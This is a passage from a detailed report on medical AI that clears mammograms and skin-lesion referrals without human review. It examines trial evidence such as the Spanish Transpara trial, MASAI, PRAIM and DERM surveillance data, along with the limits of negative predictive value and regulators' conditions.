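Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on past mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a cancer diagnosed within 39 months. The ordinary process of double reading and arbitration had a sensitivity of 67.6% and a specificity of 96.1%. With CoDoC deferring to that process, one setting raised sensitivity to 71.0% but lowered specificity to 95.1%, and another raised both, to 68.3% and 96.9%. The second setting would have reduced referrals from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women and human readings from 2.1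 to 0.7 per case. Because this test counted cancers that appeared after the screen, it is more informative about missed cancers than the German test, but both were simulations.

CoDoC did not help every system. The researchers also applied it to five commercial systems that examine chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis, and it improved three. The other two were the most accurate and already did much better than the radiologists. To see whether a better rule could have helped these two, the researchers fitted one directly to the test cases and let it defer to radiologists in up to ten separate score ranges. Even with this unfair advantage, the rule gained almost nothing, because the two systems' scores contained almost no information about when a radiologist would do better.

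### Adding what the clinic knows

Jia and colleagues argue that rules such as CoDoC and decision referral rely too heavily on the score. CoDoC, for example, can accept a confident "abnormal" result without a clinician, although a mistake there may matter much more than a mistake about a harmless finding. They propose deciding who handles a case with a wider set of "delegation criteria", which cover six things:

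- the type of task, including exactly which images and patients the software can handle
- the clinical context, such as the patient's history, symptoms and other test results
- how serious the consequences of each possible answer are
- the software's confidence
- the kinds of case on which the software tends to fail
- the kinds of case on which people tend to fail

The criteria send each case down one of three routes: AI only, clinician only, or clinician and AI together. For COBIx, the software that examines bowel biopsies, the proposed rules work like this:

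| Case | Who decides |
|---|---|
| The slide fails the quality check, or the patient has had a transplant that could cause a disease COBIx cannot detect | Pathologist only |
| COBIx is confident that the biopsy is normal, and the camera examination was normal | COBIx only |
| COBIx is confident that the biopsy is normal, but the camera examination was abnormal | Pathologist must review |
| COBIx is confident that the biopsy is abnormal | Pathologist, with the COBIx result |
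| COBIx is not confident | Pathologist, who can ask for the COBIx result |

How COBIx classifies a slide also depends on how serious each possible finding is. If even a small area looks like cancer, or like a change that could become cancer, COBIx classifies the whole slide as abnormal and a pathologist has to see it. Jia and colleagues left human failings out of the COBIx rules because the cases that pathologists find hard vary too much and COBIx may also perform poorly on them.

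Knowing the software's weaknesses helps only if someone can recognise the risky cases beforehand. Jia and colleagues cite studies of a prostate cancer tool that had trouble with several unusual forms of the disease. One was cancer altered by hormone therapy. A hospital could send every patient who has had that therapy to a pathologist, because the treatment is in their records. Another was foamy gland carcinoma, which can be identified only by examining the tissue, so no rule can pick out those patients in advance.

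Jia and colleagues propose these criteria and give a worked example but do not test them, and nobody has yet shown that the criteria work better than confidence alone. There is also some evidence that a score can reflect part of a patient's background. CoDoC had no information about age, yet it deferred more often for women over 70, on whom the mammography software did worse than the human reader. These deferrals recovered much of the lost accuracy, but CoDoC still did not beat the reader in that group.

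For software that acts alone only to clear cases, the argument for extra criteria is strong even without a trial. Sending a case to a clinician instead of clearing it cannot cause the software to miss another cancer, though it takes reading time and may lead to some needless referrals. The main danger is that staff rely on a criterion when the information it depends on is incomplete. For example, if the transplant is missing from the patient's record, the biopsy stays on the COBIx-only route.

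### Why a negative predictive value of 99.98% proves little

Developers of such software often quote its negative predictive value, although, as the English figures showed, the measure is high wherever cancer is rare. An illustration with invented numbers shows how little it can reveal about missed cancers. Suppose that 100,000 women attend screening and 700 of them have cancer. The software clears 60,000 women unread, and 14 of those have cancer. Compare this with clearing 60,000 women at random:

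| | Cleared by the software | Cleared at random |
|---|---|---|
| Women cleared unread | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Cancers among them | 14 | 420 |
| Share of all 700 cancers | 2% | 60% |
| Negative predictive value | 99.98% | 99.3% |

Random clearing would miss 30 times as many cancers, yet its negative predictive value is less than one percentage point lower.

The same thing happens with real data. Fan and colleagues re-examined an American simulation in which 0.7% of the mammograms were from women with cancer. A radiologist reading every case had a sensitivity of 90.6%. If the software first removed the 90% of mammograms that it scored lowest, the sensitivity of the whole process fell to 53.9%. By their formula, the negative predictive value fell only from 99.93% to 99.67%, even though the process would find far fewer cancers.

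Where cancer is rare, developers should therefore report how many cancers the software cleared and what share of all cancers they were. The software in the illustration would miss 2% of cancers, which readers can weigh against the work it saves.

Where the missed cancers fall on the scale also matters. In the illustration, 14 cancers among 60,000 women is an average risk of about 1 in 4,300, well below the rough threshold of 1 in 2,400 for clearing a case unread. But if 9 of the 14 were among the 10,000 cleared women with the highest scores, the risk in that group would be about 1 in 1,100. A radiologist should read those cases, so the operating point would be too high even though the average risk is below the threshold.

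### Weighing the cancers lost against the referrals avoided

In simulations that apply software to cases radiologists have already read, the software can only reduce the numbers of cancers found and needless referrals when it clears some of those cases. Sensitivity falls and specificity rises, so neither figure alone is enough to judge whether the change is worthwhile. Fan and colleagues combine the two using the ratio of harms.

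They applied this to a Norwegian simulation of 122,969 mammograms, in which two radiologists originally referred 3.2% of women and found cancer in 0.61%. Converting the published rates to 100,000 women gives the following changes:

| Mammograms cleared unread | Fewer cancers found | Fewer needless referrals | Needless referrals avoided per cancer lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | 590 | 59 |
| 50% | 30 | 1,070 | 36 |
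| 70% | 80 | 1,920 | 24 |

The published rates are rounded, so the first row is especially uncertain. Each further step misses more cancers for every needless referral it avoids, because the software has to clear cases that look more suspicious. If one missed cancer is as bad as 111 needless referrals, all three settings do more harm than good to the women screened. Clearing 30% of cases would be worthwhile only for someone who considers a missed cancer less bad than 59 needless referrals. In the American simulation, Fan and colleagues found no significant improvement at any setting and no clear loss until the software cleared more than 30% of cases.

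This calculation leaves out the value of radiologists' time. The overall loss in the Norwegian simulation was only about 10% even with 70% of cases cleared, and a service with too few readers might accept that to screen more women or report results sooner. But clearing 70% of cases may save less than 70% of reading time, because, as Jia and colleagues point out, the cleared cases are probably the ones clinicians already read fastest. The simulations also assume that radiologists would judge the remaining cases exactly as before. With more cancers among the cases they read, radiologists might refer more readily and recover some of the loss, though they could not find a cancer in a case the software had cleared.

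## Trials of AI that clears mammograms unread

Simulations have to assume how radiologists will behave once software has removed the easy cases, but researchers in Córdoba, Spain, observed this directly. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of reading the same mammograms, from 31,301 women screened between March 2022 and January 2024. One was ordinary double reading, and in the other, software cleared the cases it scored as low risk and two radiologists read the rest with its help.

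Two radiologists also read every mammogram as usual, so the software never cleared a woman on its own. A person also read every scan in the large Swedish and German studies. These studies can show which cancers the software would have missed, but none has followed women whose scans nobody read.

### The Spanish trial

The software was Transpara, made by ScreenPoint Medical, which gives each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 7 counted as low risk, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, a summary of the trial that gives these results:

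| | Ordinary double reading | Software clears low-risk cases |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms that radiologists read | 31,301 | 11,384 |
| Readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 (6.3 per 1,000) | 228 (7.3 per 1,000) |
| Women referred | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Women referred needlessly | 4.2% | 4.8% |

The number of readings fell by 63.6% and the detection rate rose by 15.2%. Referrals rose by 14.8%, and on this measure the new strategy failed its planned non-inferiority test, which checks that a new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The margin was a relative increase of 5%, and the low end of the 95% confidence interval was 9.0%.

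The failure matters less than it may seem. About 13% of the referred women had cancer under either strategy, and there were roughly 190 more needless referrals for 30 more cancers found, or about six for each extra cancer. Someone who thinks a missed cancer is 100 times as bad as a needless referral would consider that worthwhile. The benefit is less certain, though, because the number of invasive cancers found rose by only 10.1%, while the number still confined to the milk ducts, some of which would never have caused harm, rose by 35%.

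The new strategy both cleared low-risk mammograms unread and gave radiologists the software's help with the rest. All of the extra cancers were found among the 11,384 mammograms that radiologists read with that help. Clearing mammograms unread can only reduce the number of cancers found, so the extra cancers are not evidence for doing it. Radiologists might have found even more if they had also read the low-risk cases.

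Ordinary double reading found 24 cancers that the new strategy missed. Of these, 11 were among the 19,917 mammograms that the software had cleared unread. Radiologists using the software had looked at the other 13 and not referred the women. But the new strategy found 54 cancers that ordinary reading missed. ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) compares those 54 with the 11, which makes its product look better than a fair comparison with all 24 would.

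Most of the 11 cancers were hard to see, as ScreenPoint reports that 91% of them, which must be 10, were spotted by only one of the two ordinary readers. Even so, 11 cancers in 19,917 mammograms is about 1 in 1,800, and the true risk was higher because readers miss some cancers too. That exceeds the rough threshold of 1 in 2,400 worked out earlier for leaving a case unread, so by that standard Transpara cleared slightly too many cases. However, finding those 11 cancers took nearly 40,000 readings, and a service short of readers might reasonably use that time elsewhere.

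### Ordinary mammograms and tomosynthesis

The results differed by type of imaging. Of the women in the trial, 17,333 had ordinary digital mammograms and 13,968 had tomosynthesis, the layered kind of X-ray. Elías-Cabot and colleagues found these changes when software cleared the low-risk cases:

| | Digital mammography | Tomosynthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Readings | Down 62.1% | Down 65.5% |
| Cancers found | Up 1.6 per 1,000 women | About the same |
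| Women referred | Up 1.3 percentage points | About the same |

Nine of the 11 cancers that the software cleared were in tomosynthesis examinations. The workload figures imply that it cleared about 9,150 of these examinations and 10,760 ordinary mammograms, so it missed about 1 cancer per 1,000 tomosynthesis examinations cleared and 1 per 5,400 ordinary mammograms cleared. This doesn't prove that the software is worse at tomosynthesis. Radiologists may see more tumours in layered images and so catch more of the software's mistakes. If they missed a similar tumour in an ordinary mammogram, the examination would have been counted as correctly cleared.

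Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that the researchers asked for more work on tomosynthesis. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, describe a study of 30,724 past tomosynthesis examinations in Norway. It found that software could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.

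### Why the Spanish trial cannot compare interval cancers

A paired trial applies both strategies to every woman, so differences in age, breast density or family history cannot favour one of them. The comparison depends on the cases where the strategies disagree. This design is why a trial of 31,301 women could detect a difference of one cancer per 1,000.

In the trial, an ordinary reader saw the cancers of the 11 women whom the software cleared, and doctors diagnosed them. Had the software decided alone, these women would have received normal results, and their cancers might have turned up as lumps a year later, at the next screen after two years, or never. Doctors also diagnosed the 54 women whose cancers only the new strategy found. The drawback is that nobody can now learn how many of these tumours would have become interval cancers if they had been missed.

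Cancers that both strategies missed can appear later, but they add equally to the number each missed. Following the 19,917 women whose mammograms the software cleared would show how many cancers were present besides the 11, but not whether double reading alone would have led to more or fewer interval cancers.

### MASAI

Comparing interval cancers requires separate groups of women, preferably assigned at random. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women, half to ordinary double reading and half to reading with AI. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports that the trial used the same version of Transpara as the Spanish trial. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9 and two read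 those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues (2026) report the outcomes over the next two years in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The counts of all interval cancers come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | Reading with AI | Ordinary double reading |
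|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers over 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This result passed the trial's non-inferiority test, which allowed an increase of up to 20%, but it did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

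The sensitivities imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers at screening with AI and 262 without it, a difference of about 76, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers with AI. Most of the extra cancers would not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have been found at the next screen or later, and some perhaps never. The 30 extra cancers found in the Spanish trial are therefore not evidence that 30 interval cancers were prevented.

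MASAI is good evidence that most mammograms don't need a second reader, but much weaker evidence that they can go unread, because a radiologist looked at every low-scoring scan and could find a cancer that the software had rated as unlikely. Radiologists did 44% less reading in MASAI, compared with 63.6% less in Spain.

### PRAIM

The PRAIM study, described in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, tested Vara's software at 12 German screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. It covered 463,094 women, or 461,818 after the researchers excluded cancelled examinations and those with no recorded outcome. Vara paid for the study, as MedTech Dive reports, and employs several of the researchers.

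Vara's software used the decision referral rule that Leibig and colleagues had simulated. It tagged 56.7% of mammograms as normal and applied the safety net to the most suspicious 1.5%. Two radiologists still read every case, and each could choose, case by case, between Vara's viewer and an ordinary one. A case went into the AI group if at least one of them used Vara's viewer. That group had 260,739 women, and for more than half of them only one reader had used the software.

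This freedom made the two groups harder to compare. Radiologists could see in their list of cases which ones were tagged normal before opening any images. Some read all the tagged cases in Vara's viewer, then switched to another for the rest, partly because Vara's couldn't enlarge all four images together, so the harder cases tended to end up in the control group. The researchers had to replace their planned analysis with one that gave most weight to comparable cases, meaning those that had the same tag and were read by pairs of radiologists who sometimes used the software and sometimes didn't.

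| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Referrals, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Referrals, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment more than doubled the gain in detection and turned an increase in the referral rate into a slight decrease. It may well be right, since the method found almost no effect when the researchers tested it on a made-up intervention that should have had none. But unlike MASAI's result, this one depends on a statistical correction.

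### What PRAIM shows about clearing cases unread

Radiologists also read the tagged mammograms and found 45 cancers in 262,055 cases, or about 1 in 5,800. Clearing those mammograms unread would have missed these cancers, which made up 1.6% of all the cancers in the study. The rate is well below the threshold of 1 in 2,400.

The researchers also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged cases. Detection would have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, instead of 17.6% higher, and referrals would have been 15.0% lower. The software would have removed 56.7% of the readings but a smaller share of the reading time, because radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on a tagged case and 67 seconds on any other. Those averages imply a time saving of about 43%.

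As in Spain, most of the benefit did not come from clearing cases. In the AI group, the safety net led radiologists to 204 cancers in cases they had first judged normal, while leaving the tagged cases unread would have meant missing 20. A screening service could keep the safety net and still have radiologists read every case.

Whether a screening programme should clear the tagged cases unread depends on how it weighs missed cancers against needless referrals. Reading these cases led to 3,067 referrals, of which 45 found cancer, so clearing them unread would have avoided about 67 needless referrals for each cancer missed. Fan and colleagues estimated that European double readers treat a missed cancer as 111 times as bad as a needless referral. By that ratio, reading the tagged cases did the women more good than harm. But it took about 11,600 readings to find each cancer, so the main argument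 for leaving the cases unread is that readers' time is scarce.

The count of 45 may also be too low. Radiologists found a cancer in 1 of every 4,300 tagged cases in the control group but only 1 of every 7,700 in the AI group. Readers who saw the word "normal" may have looked less carefully, and half of the tagged cases that were timed took 16 seconds or less. The numbers are small and the groups were not random, so the difference could have another cause. The study also counted only cancers found through screening. The researchers planned to look at interval cancers after two to three years, which would show how many tagged cases had cancers that the software and both readers missed.

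### What Vara's certificate permits

The European certificate that Vara announced on 2 September 2026 allows its software to clear mammograms unread in organised screening, but not those of women with symptoms. Whether a programme may use it still depends on each country's guidelines. Vara (2026) describes PRAIM as "an important evidence base" for the certificate.

The Next Web correctly objects that PRAIM did not test unread clearing, since radiologists read every case. If the researchers had hidden the tags from the radiologists, counting the cancers among tagged cases would have tested unread clearing about as well as the Spanish trial did. The radiologists could see the tags, but PRAIM's data are still valuable because they include 13 times as many cleared cases as the Spanish trial, from 12 sites instead of one.

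Other differences between the study and the certificate are harder to dismiss:

- PRAIM used only ordinary mammograms, but Vara says it is certified for tomosynthesis as well, where Transpara cleared most of its missed cancers.
- Two radiologists read every suspicious case in PRAIM, while the certificate requires only one.
- Vara updated its AI models three times during the study, which ended in February 2023, so a programme that starts now may not get the models that produced those results.

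The second difference could matter most, because Vara already had approval for its software to act as an independent second reader. A programme that used both functions would have no human reader for most women and one human reader for the rest. PRAIM's results do not cover that arrangement, and a single reader would find fewer of the cancers that the software scores too low for a safety-net warning than two would.

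Vara replies that no single study could be enough. It says the algorithm's accuracy was not the main obstacle to certification. Accuracy can change when the software is used with new scanners, at new sites or on a different age group, so the company relied on its record of every case since 2019 and on a monitoring system that can return a site to full human reading. Vara does not expect programmes to switch immediately, and says the certificate makes larger studies of autonomous use possible.

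This argument has some merit, because a trial finished in 2023 provides little evidence about a scanner installed in 2027. But the monitoring record before September 2026 comes from cases that radiologists could also read, so it has the same gap as PRAIM. Monitoring also can't reveal missed cancers until they appear, which may take years.

Vara also describes a simulation by Bunk, Byng and colleagues that included interval cancers, which addresses one weakness of the earlier simulation by Leibig and colleagues. Bunk, Byng and colleagues applied decision referral to 24,501 past mammograms, including 2,105 from women with cancers found at screening and 2,396 from women with interval cancers. The software could have cleared 50.7% of cases for each radiologist, and the sensitivity of the whole programme rose by 3.9 percentage points from 59.7%. However, the improvement again combines the safety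 net's gains with the losses from clearing, and it depends on an assumption about how radiologists would respond to the warnings.

### A product that did badly in Britain

Other software has performed much worse. Three radiologists at the breast screening unit in Derby and Burton, England, ran a commercial product on 9,547 cases between December 2023 and March 2024, without affecting the women's care. AuntMinnieEurope reports that the software would have referred 13.6% of the women, while the human readers referred 3.2%. The software missed 8 of the 91 cancers. A review of 1,135 cases that only the software had flagged led to one extra referral, and that woman did not have cancer.

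The radiologists concluded that the product was not accurate enough for the NHS programme and not safe as a sole reader. Health Imaging's *AI 'not safe' to be implemented as a solo reader* suggests that the product raised so many false alarms because it could not use earlier mammograms.

Its operating point was set for referring women, not for picking out the safest cases to leave unread, so it cleared far more cases than the other two products did:

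| | Share of cases the software cleared or tagged normal | Cancers that readers found among them | Share of all cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vara in PRAIM | 56.7% | 45, or 1 in 5,800 | 1.6% |
| Transpara in Spain | 63.6% | 11, or 1 in 1,800 | 4.4% |
| The product in Derby and Burton | 86.4% | 8, or 1 in 1,000 | 8.8% |

A lower operating point would probably have caught some of the eight missed cancers, but perhaps not all. Both human readers had flagged seven of them, so they were not subtle, unlike most of the cancers that Transpara cleared. The radiologists also found no pattern in the type of cancer or breast tissue that could have been used to send such cases to a person. The product had passed a check on the unit's own past cases, more than 23,000 of which were used to set and test its thresholds. The exact rate is uncertain, because there were only eight missed cancers at one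 of the 14 participating sites, but good results with Vara or Transpara do not show that another company's software is safe.

### The British trial of nearly 700,000 women

The UK National Screening Committee considers the evidence too weak to add AI to the NHS screening programme. A trial called EDITH is meant to provide stronger evidence. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported its launch on 23 November 2026, with nearly 700,000 women due to take part over three years. The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), gives a target of 660,000 women at about 30 centres.

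Each centre will use one AI product, chosen at random, and will assign whole clinic days at random to one of three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who reads the mammograms |
|---|---|
| Ordinary screening | Two people |
| AI as second reader | One person, then the software |
| AI used first | One person if the software gives a low score, two if it gives a high one |

Humans arbitrate disagreements and, in the third arrangement, any case with a very high score. An AI arrangement counts as better only if it finds at least one more cancer per 1,000 women, and the researchers will accept no more than two extra referrals per 1,000. Many earlier studies left out women whose images the software cannot read, such as those with breast implants. This trial will include them in the group they were assigned to, so the results should show what a service would actually gain.

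EDITH should help the NHS decide whether software can replace one of the two people who read each mammogram, and which products are good enough. It will not test clearing mammograms unread, because at least one person reads every mammogram in all three arrangements. The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* warns that the trial will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

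According to its registry entry, the trial will run until July 2029, when the researchers plan a first analysis of detection and referrals. Results on interval cancers will take longer, because each woman must first have another screen or more than three years of follow-up. The last women are due to join in November 2028, so those results cannot arrive before the end of 2031.

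## AI that discharges patients with suspected skin cancer

People read every scan in the large trials of breast-screening software, but some English hospitals use skin-cancer software with less human review. DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), made by the London company Skin Analytics, assesses photographs of moles and other marks on the skin. Chelsea and Westminster Hospital's *Trust expands use of regulated AI to safely speed up patient access* reports that DERM now discharges patients with benign lesions there without a dermatologist checking the decision.

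### One patient's route through the pathway

Suppose a man shows his GP a growing dark patch on his back. The GP thinks it could be cancer and refers him urgently. His first appointment is with a photographer or healthcare assistant, who records his medical history, asks for his consent and photographs the patch with a smartphone. They take one of the photographs through a dermoscope, a magnifying lens that clips onto the phone, and DERM analyses that image.

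The same member of staff checks whether DERM can be used. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas and colleagues, 2023) lists the exclusions. DERM does not assess children, open ulcers, lesions too large for the lens, or lesions hidden by hair, tattoos or scars. It also cannot be used under the nails, on the palms, soles or genitals, or on lesions that have already been biopsied. A dermatologist assesses these cases instead.

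DERM gives each lesion one of seven labels. Three are cancers: melanoma, which causes most skin cancer deaths; squamous cell carcinoma, which can spread; and basal cell carcinoma, which grows slowly and rarely spreads. Three more are pre-cancers or abnormal moles, and the last is "benign". Each disease has its own threshold, and DERM reports the most serious disease whose threshold the lesion crosses, even if a harmless diagnosis is more likely. In the 2023 study, the company had set the thresholds to catch at least 95% of melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas and 90% of basal cell carcinomas.

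If DERM labels every lesion benign, the hospital can discharge the man from the urgent pathway. He gets his result with advice to keep watching the patch and come back if it changes. If he has a harmless condition that still needs treatment, he can have a routine dermatology appointment instead. If DERM gives any lesion another label, a hospital dermatologist looks at the photographs and chooses between discharge, follow-up and a biopsy. Like Vara's software, DERM therefore acts alone only when it clears a case.

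Hospitals can decide how urgently to see patients whose lesions receive less serious labels, and this choice carries a risk. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) reports three cancers, one of them an invasive melanoma, among lesions that DERM had labelled actinic keratosis, a common pre-cancer. The hospital in the study saw these patients in clinic anyway. A hospital that gave them routine appointments might have diagnosed the melanoma much later.

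### Why this group is unlike a screening population

Cancer is about six times as common among people urgently referred for suspected skin cancer as among women having a routine mammogram. Software with the same sensitivity in both settings would therefore miss about six times as many cancers per 1,000 people in the skin pathway.

When DERM discharges a patient, it also overrules a doctor who suspected cancer, whereas a normal mammogram confirms what everyone expected. The discharged patient has no later screening appointment. But he can see the lesion and go back to his GP if it grows, which a woman with a small tumour deep in the breast cannot do.

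### The latest surveillance data

McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, in *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, report on 150,854 patients seen between December 2023 and November 2025. All six authors work for Skin Analytics. DERM assessed 116,419 lesions, and 90,236 of them had a known outcome:

| Type of lesion | Number | Sensitivity | Missed (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
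| Melanoma | 1,889 | 96.9% | 59 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 2,334 | 98.1% | 44 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 5,420 | 97.9% | 114 |
| Pre-cancers | 2,651 | 94.6% | 143 |

For invasive melanoma, the kind that has grown beyond the top layer of skin, sensitivity was 98.1%. The negative predictive value was 99.5% for all skin cancers and 99.9% for melanoma, so about 1 in 200 cleared lesions was a cancer and about 1 in 1,000 was a melanoma. By comparison, radiologists found cancer in 1 in 1,800 of the mammograms that Transpara cleared in Spain. But more than half of the skin cancers were basal cell carcinomas, and missing one of those usually does far less harm than missing a breast cancer.

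DERM correctly cleared 87.1% of the lesions that a dermatologist had judged benign by eye, but only 23.7% of those that a biopsy had shown to be benign. Dermatologists biopsy lesions that look suspicious, so the second group consists of harmless lesions that resemble cancer. DERM therefore mostly saves dermatologists from looking at lesions they would have dismissed quickly. McLauchlan and colleagues say it could also avoid nearly a quarter of unnecessary biopsies, but this is true only if nobody else would have sent those patients for one.

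These results apply to recent versions of DERM, and updates can change its performance considerably. Thomas and colleagues, some of whom worked for the company, compared two earlier versions at hospitals in Birmingham and West Suffolk in 2021 and 2022. The older version cleared 41% to 49% of benign lesions and the newer one 70% to 73%. In Birmingham, the share of assessed patients DERM proposed to discharge rose from 27% to 41%. The newer version labelled all 76 melanomas correctly and flagged every other common skin cancer. However, sensitivity for all lesions that needed a referral, including pre-cancers, fell from 93.4% to 87.4% in Birmingham, so some of the extra discharges were mistakes.

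### How the true diagnosis of a cleared lesion is known

Every cancer in the surveillance data was confirmed by biopsy, but most cleared lesions are never biopsied. Instead, a dermatologist reviews the photographs (a "second read"), and if they agree that the lesion is harmless, it counts as a correct clearance. A melanoma missed by both DERM and the second reader would therefore improve DERM's score. In the 2023 study, the second readers were dermatologists who worked with Skin Analytics.

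A dermatologist's opinion based on a photograph is a weak test of whether the AI system DERM was right. NHS England's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* (2024), a white paper by the consultancy Edge Health, describes 106 lesions that DERM labelled melanoma but that hospital dermatologists had thought benign when they reviewed the case remotely. The white paper presents these as extra melanomas that DERM recognised. They are good evidence for DERM, but they would also make up about one in eight of the 835 melanomas in the white paper's data. All 106 patients eventually had a biopsy, so the dermatologists did not simply send them home.

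Follow-up after discharge could correct the count, but it has been short. Thomas and colleagues counted a discharge as a miss only if the patient came back with cancer within six months. The white paper reports 24 lesions that patients returned with after discharge, on average 16 months later. Eleven were cancers, including one melanoma. Some of these may have become cancerous after discharge, but a six-month limit would miss many of the cancers that were already present.

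The study by McLauchlan and colleagues has the same gap as the breast studies. It included only lesions that had a second read, so its figures do not show what happens to patients whom DERM discharges alone.

### The comparison with dermatologists

The white paper also includes a comparison that makes DERM look better than dermatologists. It reports a negative predictive value for melanoma of 99.8% for DERM and 98.9% for dermatologists. If the two figures were comparable, a lesion that DERM ruled out would be about a fifth as likely to be a melanoma as one that a dermatologist ruled out.

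The figures for DERM and for dermatologists are not comparable. DERM's figure comes from 33,693 lesions at ten NHS services, 2.5% of them melanomas. The dermatologists' figure comes from two published studies with a total of 1,714 lesions, only about 46 of them melanomas. Edge Health had found 19 studies of face-to-face assessment but used these two because melanoma was about as common in them as among DERM's patients. Matching the rates was sensible, since calling every lesion harmless would be right 97.5% of the time in DERM's group and much less often where melanoma is common. But it left very little data on the dermatologists. DERM's group also excluded the kinds of lesion it cannot assess, and dermatologists' opinions partly determined which of its clearances counted as correct.

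The 99.8% also covers lesions that DERM would not have discharged, because it counts every lesion that DERM did not label melanoma, including those it flagged as another cancer. DERM failed to label 59 melanomas as melanoma, but it flagged 19 of them as something else suspicious, so a dermatologist would have reviewed them. It would have cleared the other 40, or 4.8% of all the melanomas. At least 17 of those 40 had not grown beyond the top layer of skin.

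Earnshaw and colleagues, who work at a hospital trust in North West England, made a fairer comparison by using the same lesions for both. They examined 353 that had been biopsied:

| | DERM | Dermatologists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95.3% | 88.5% |
| Specificity | 21% | 61% |
| Negative predictive value | 85% | 88% |

DERM caught more cancers than the dermatologists but raised many more false alarms, and its advantage in negative predictive value disappeared. The lesions were hard for both to classify, because each had worried a dermatologist enough to justify a biopsy. The comparison was also unfair to the dermatologists in one respect, because it counted a cancer as missed if cancer wasn't their first diagnosis, even though they had sent the patient for a biopsy. DERM may well be as good as a dermatologist at catching skin cancer, but there is no good evidence that it is five times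 safer.

### What second readers found

The best available estimate of the cancers DERM would miss if used autonomously comes from dermatologists' checks of its proposed discharges. In addition to the two studies already described, NIHR ARC KSS's *Evaluation of Deep Ensemble for the Recognition of Malignancy (DERM)* summarises a four-site evaluation commissioned by the Department of Health and Social Care.

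| | DERM decisions checked | Cancers found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues, older version | 1,561 | 12 | 1 in 130 |
| Thomas and colleagues, newer version | 1,783 | 0 | None |
| NIHR ARC KSS | About 2,090 | 7 | 1 in 300 |
| Earnshaw and colleagues | 311 | 4 | 1 in 78 |

The numbers are so small that all the results are roughly consistent with the company's 1 in 200, except the newer version's perfect result. Three of the four cancers that Earnshaw and colleagues found were basal cell carcinomas, as were most of the seven in the government evaluation.

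Earnshaw and colleagues conclude that removing human review may be premature, but the government evaluation supports removing it more strongly than they allow. Second readers in that evaluation overturned 754 discharges, or 36%, to find seven cancers, so more than 100 patients had a further review for each cancer found. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) gives the price of a second read by the company's dermatologists as £17. At that price, the second reads would have cost about £5,000 per cancer found, excluding the further reviews. A health service could reasonably decide to spend the money and the dermatologists' time elsewhere, if the second readers were not missing many cancers themselves.

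### NICE's conditions

In May 2025, NICE recommended using DERM for three years while Skin Analytics gathers more evidence. NICE's committee had first proposed more research instead. Hospitals may use DERM with or without a second read, but they must monitor its performance, and NICE can withdraw the recommendation if Skin Analytics does not provide the evidence.

NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) identifies two gaps in the evidence on DERM as essential to fill. The first is how using DERM affects the service, compared with having dermatologists review photographs without it, including the number of appointments and biopsies, the time to diagnosis and the share of lesions DERM can assess. The second is its accuracy on black and brown skin. NICE would also like better evidence on how DERM's accuracy compares with that of dermatologists reviewing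 photographs, and wants results for DERM both alone and with a second read.

It is less clear who has to collect this data. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* recommends that hospital trusts collect it together with the company. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* tells hospitals that only the company is obliged to collect it and that their own participation is voluntary. If many hospitals decline, NICE may know little more about autonomous use in 2028 than it did in 2025.

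NHS England also advises hospitals to consider starting with a second read and to move to autonomous use "once there is local confidence in implementation practices". During the trial period, staff can learn to take good photographs and apply the exclusions correctly, but the hospital cannot learn much about missed cancers. If 1 in 200 proposed discharges is a cancer, a hospital that checks 400 should expect about two, but could see none or five by chance. NHS England does not specify how many cases to check or what rate of missed cancers would rule out autonomous use.

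Lay members of NICE's committee worried about using DERM without a professional's review, and many other people seem to share their priorities. The University of Bristol's *People want AI skin cancer checks to be safe* (2026) describes a survey of more than 2,300 patients, GPs and members of the public. Every group cared most about avoiding missed cancers, and participants preferred tools used by clinicians in GP surgeries to ones that patients use alone at home.

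### The exception for black and brown skin

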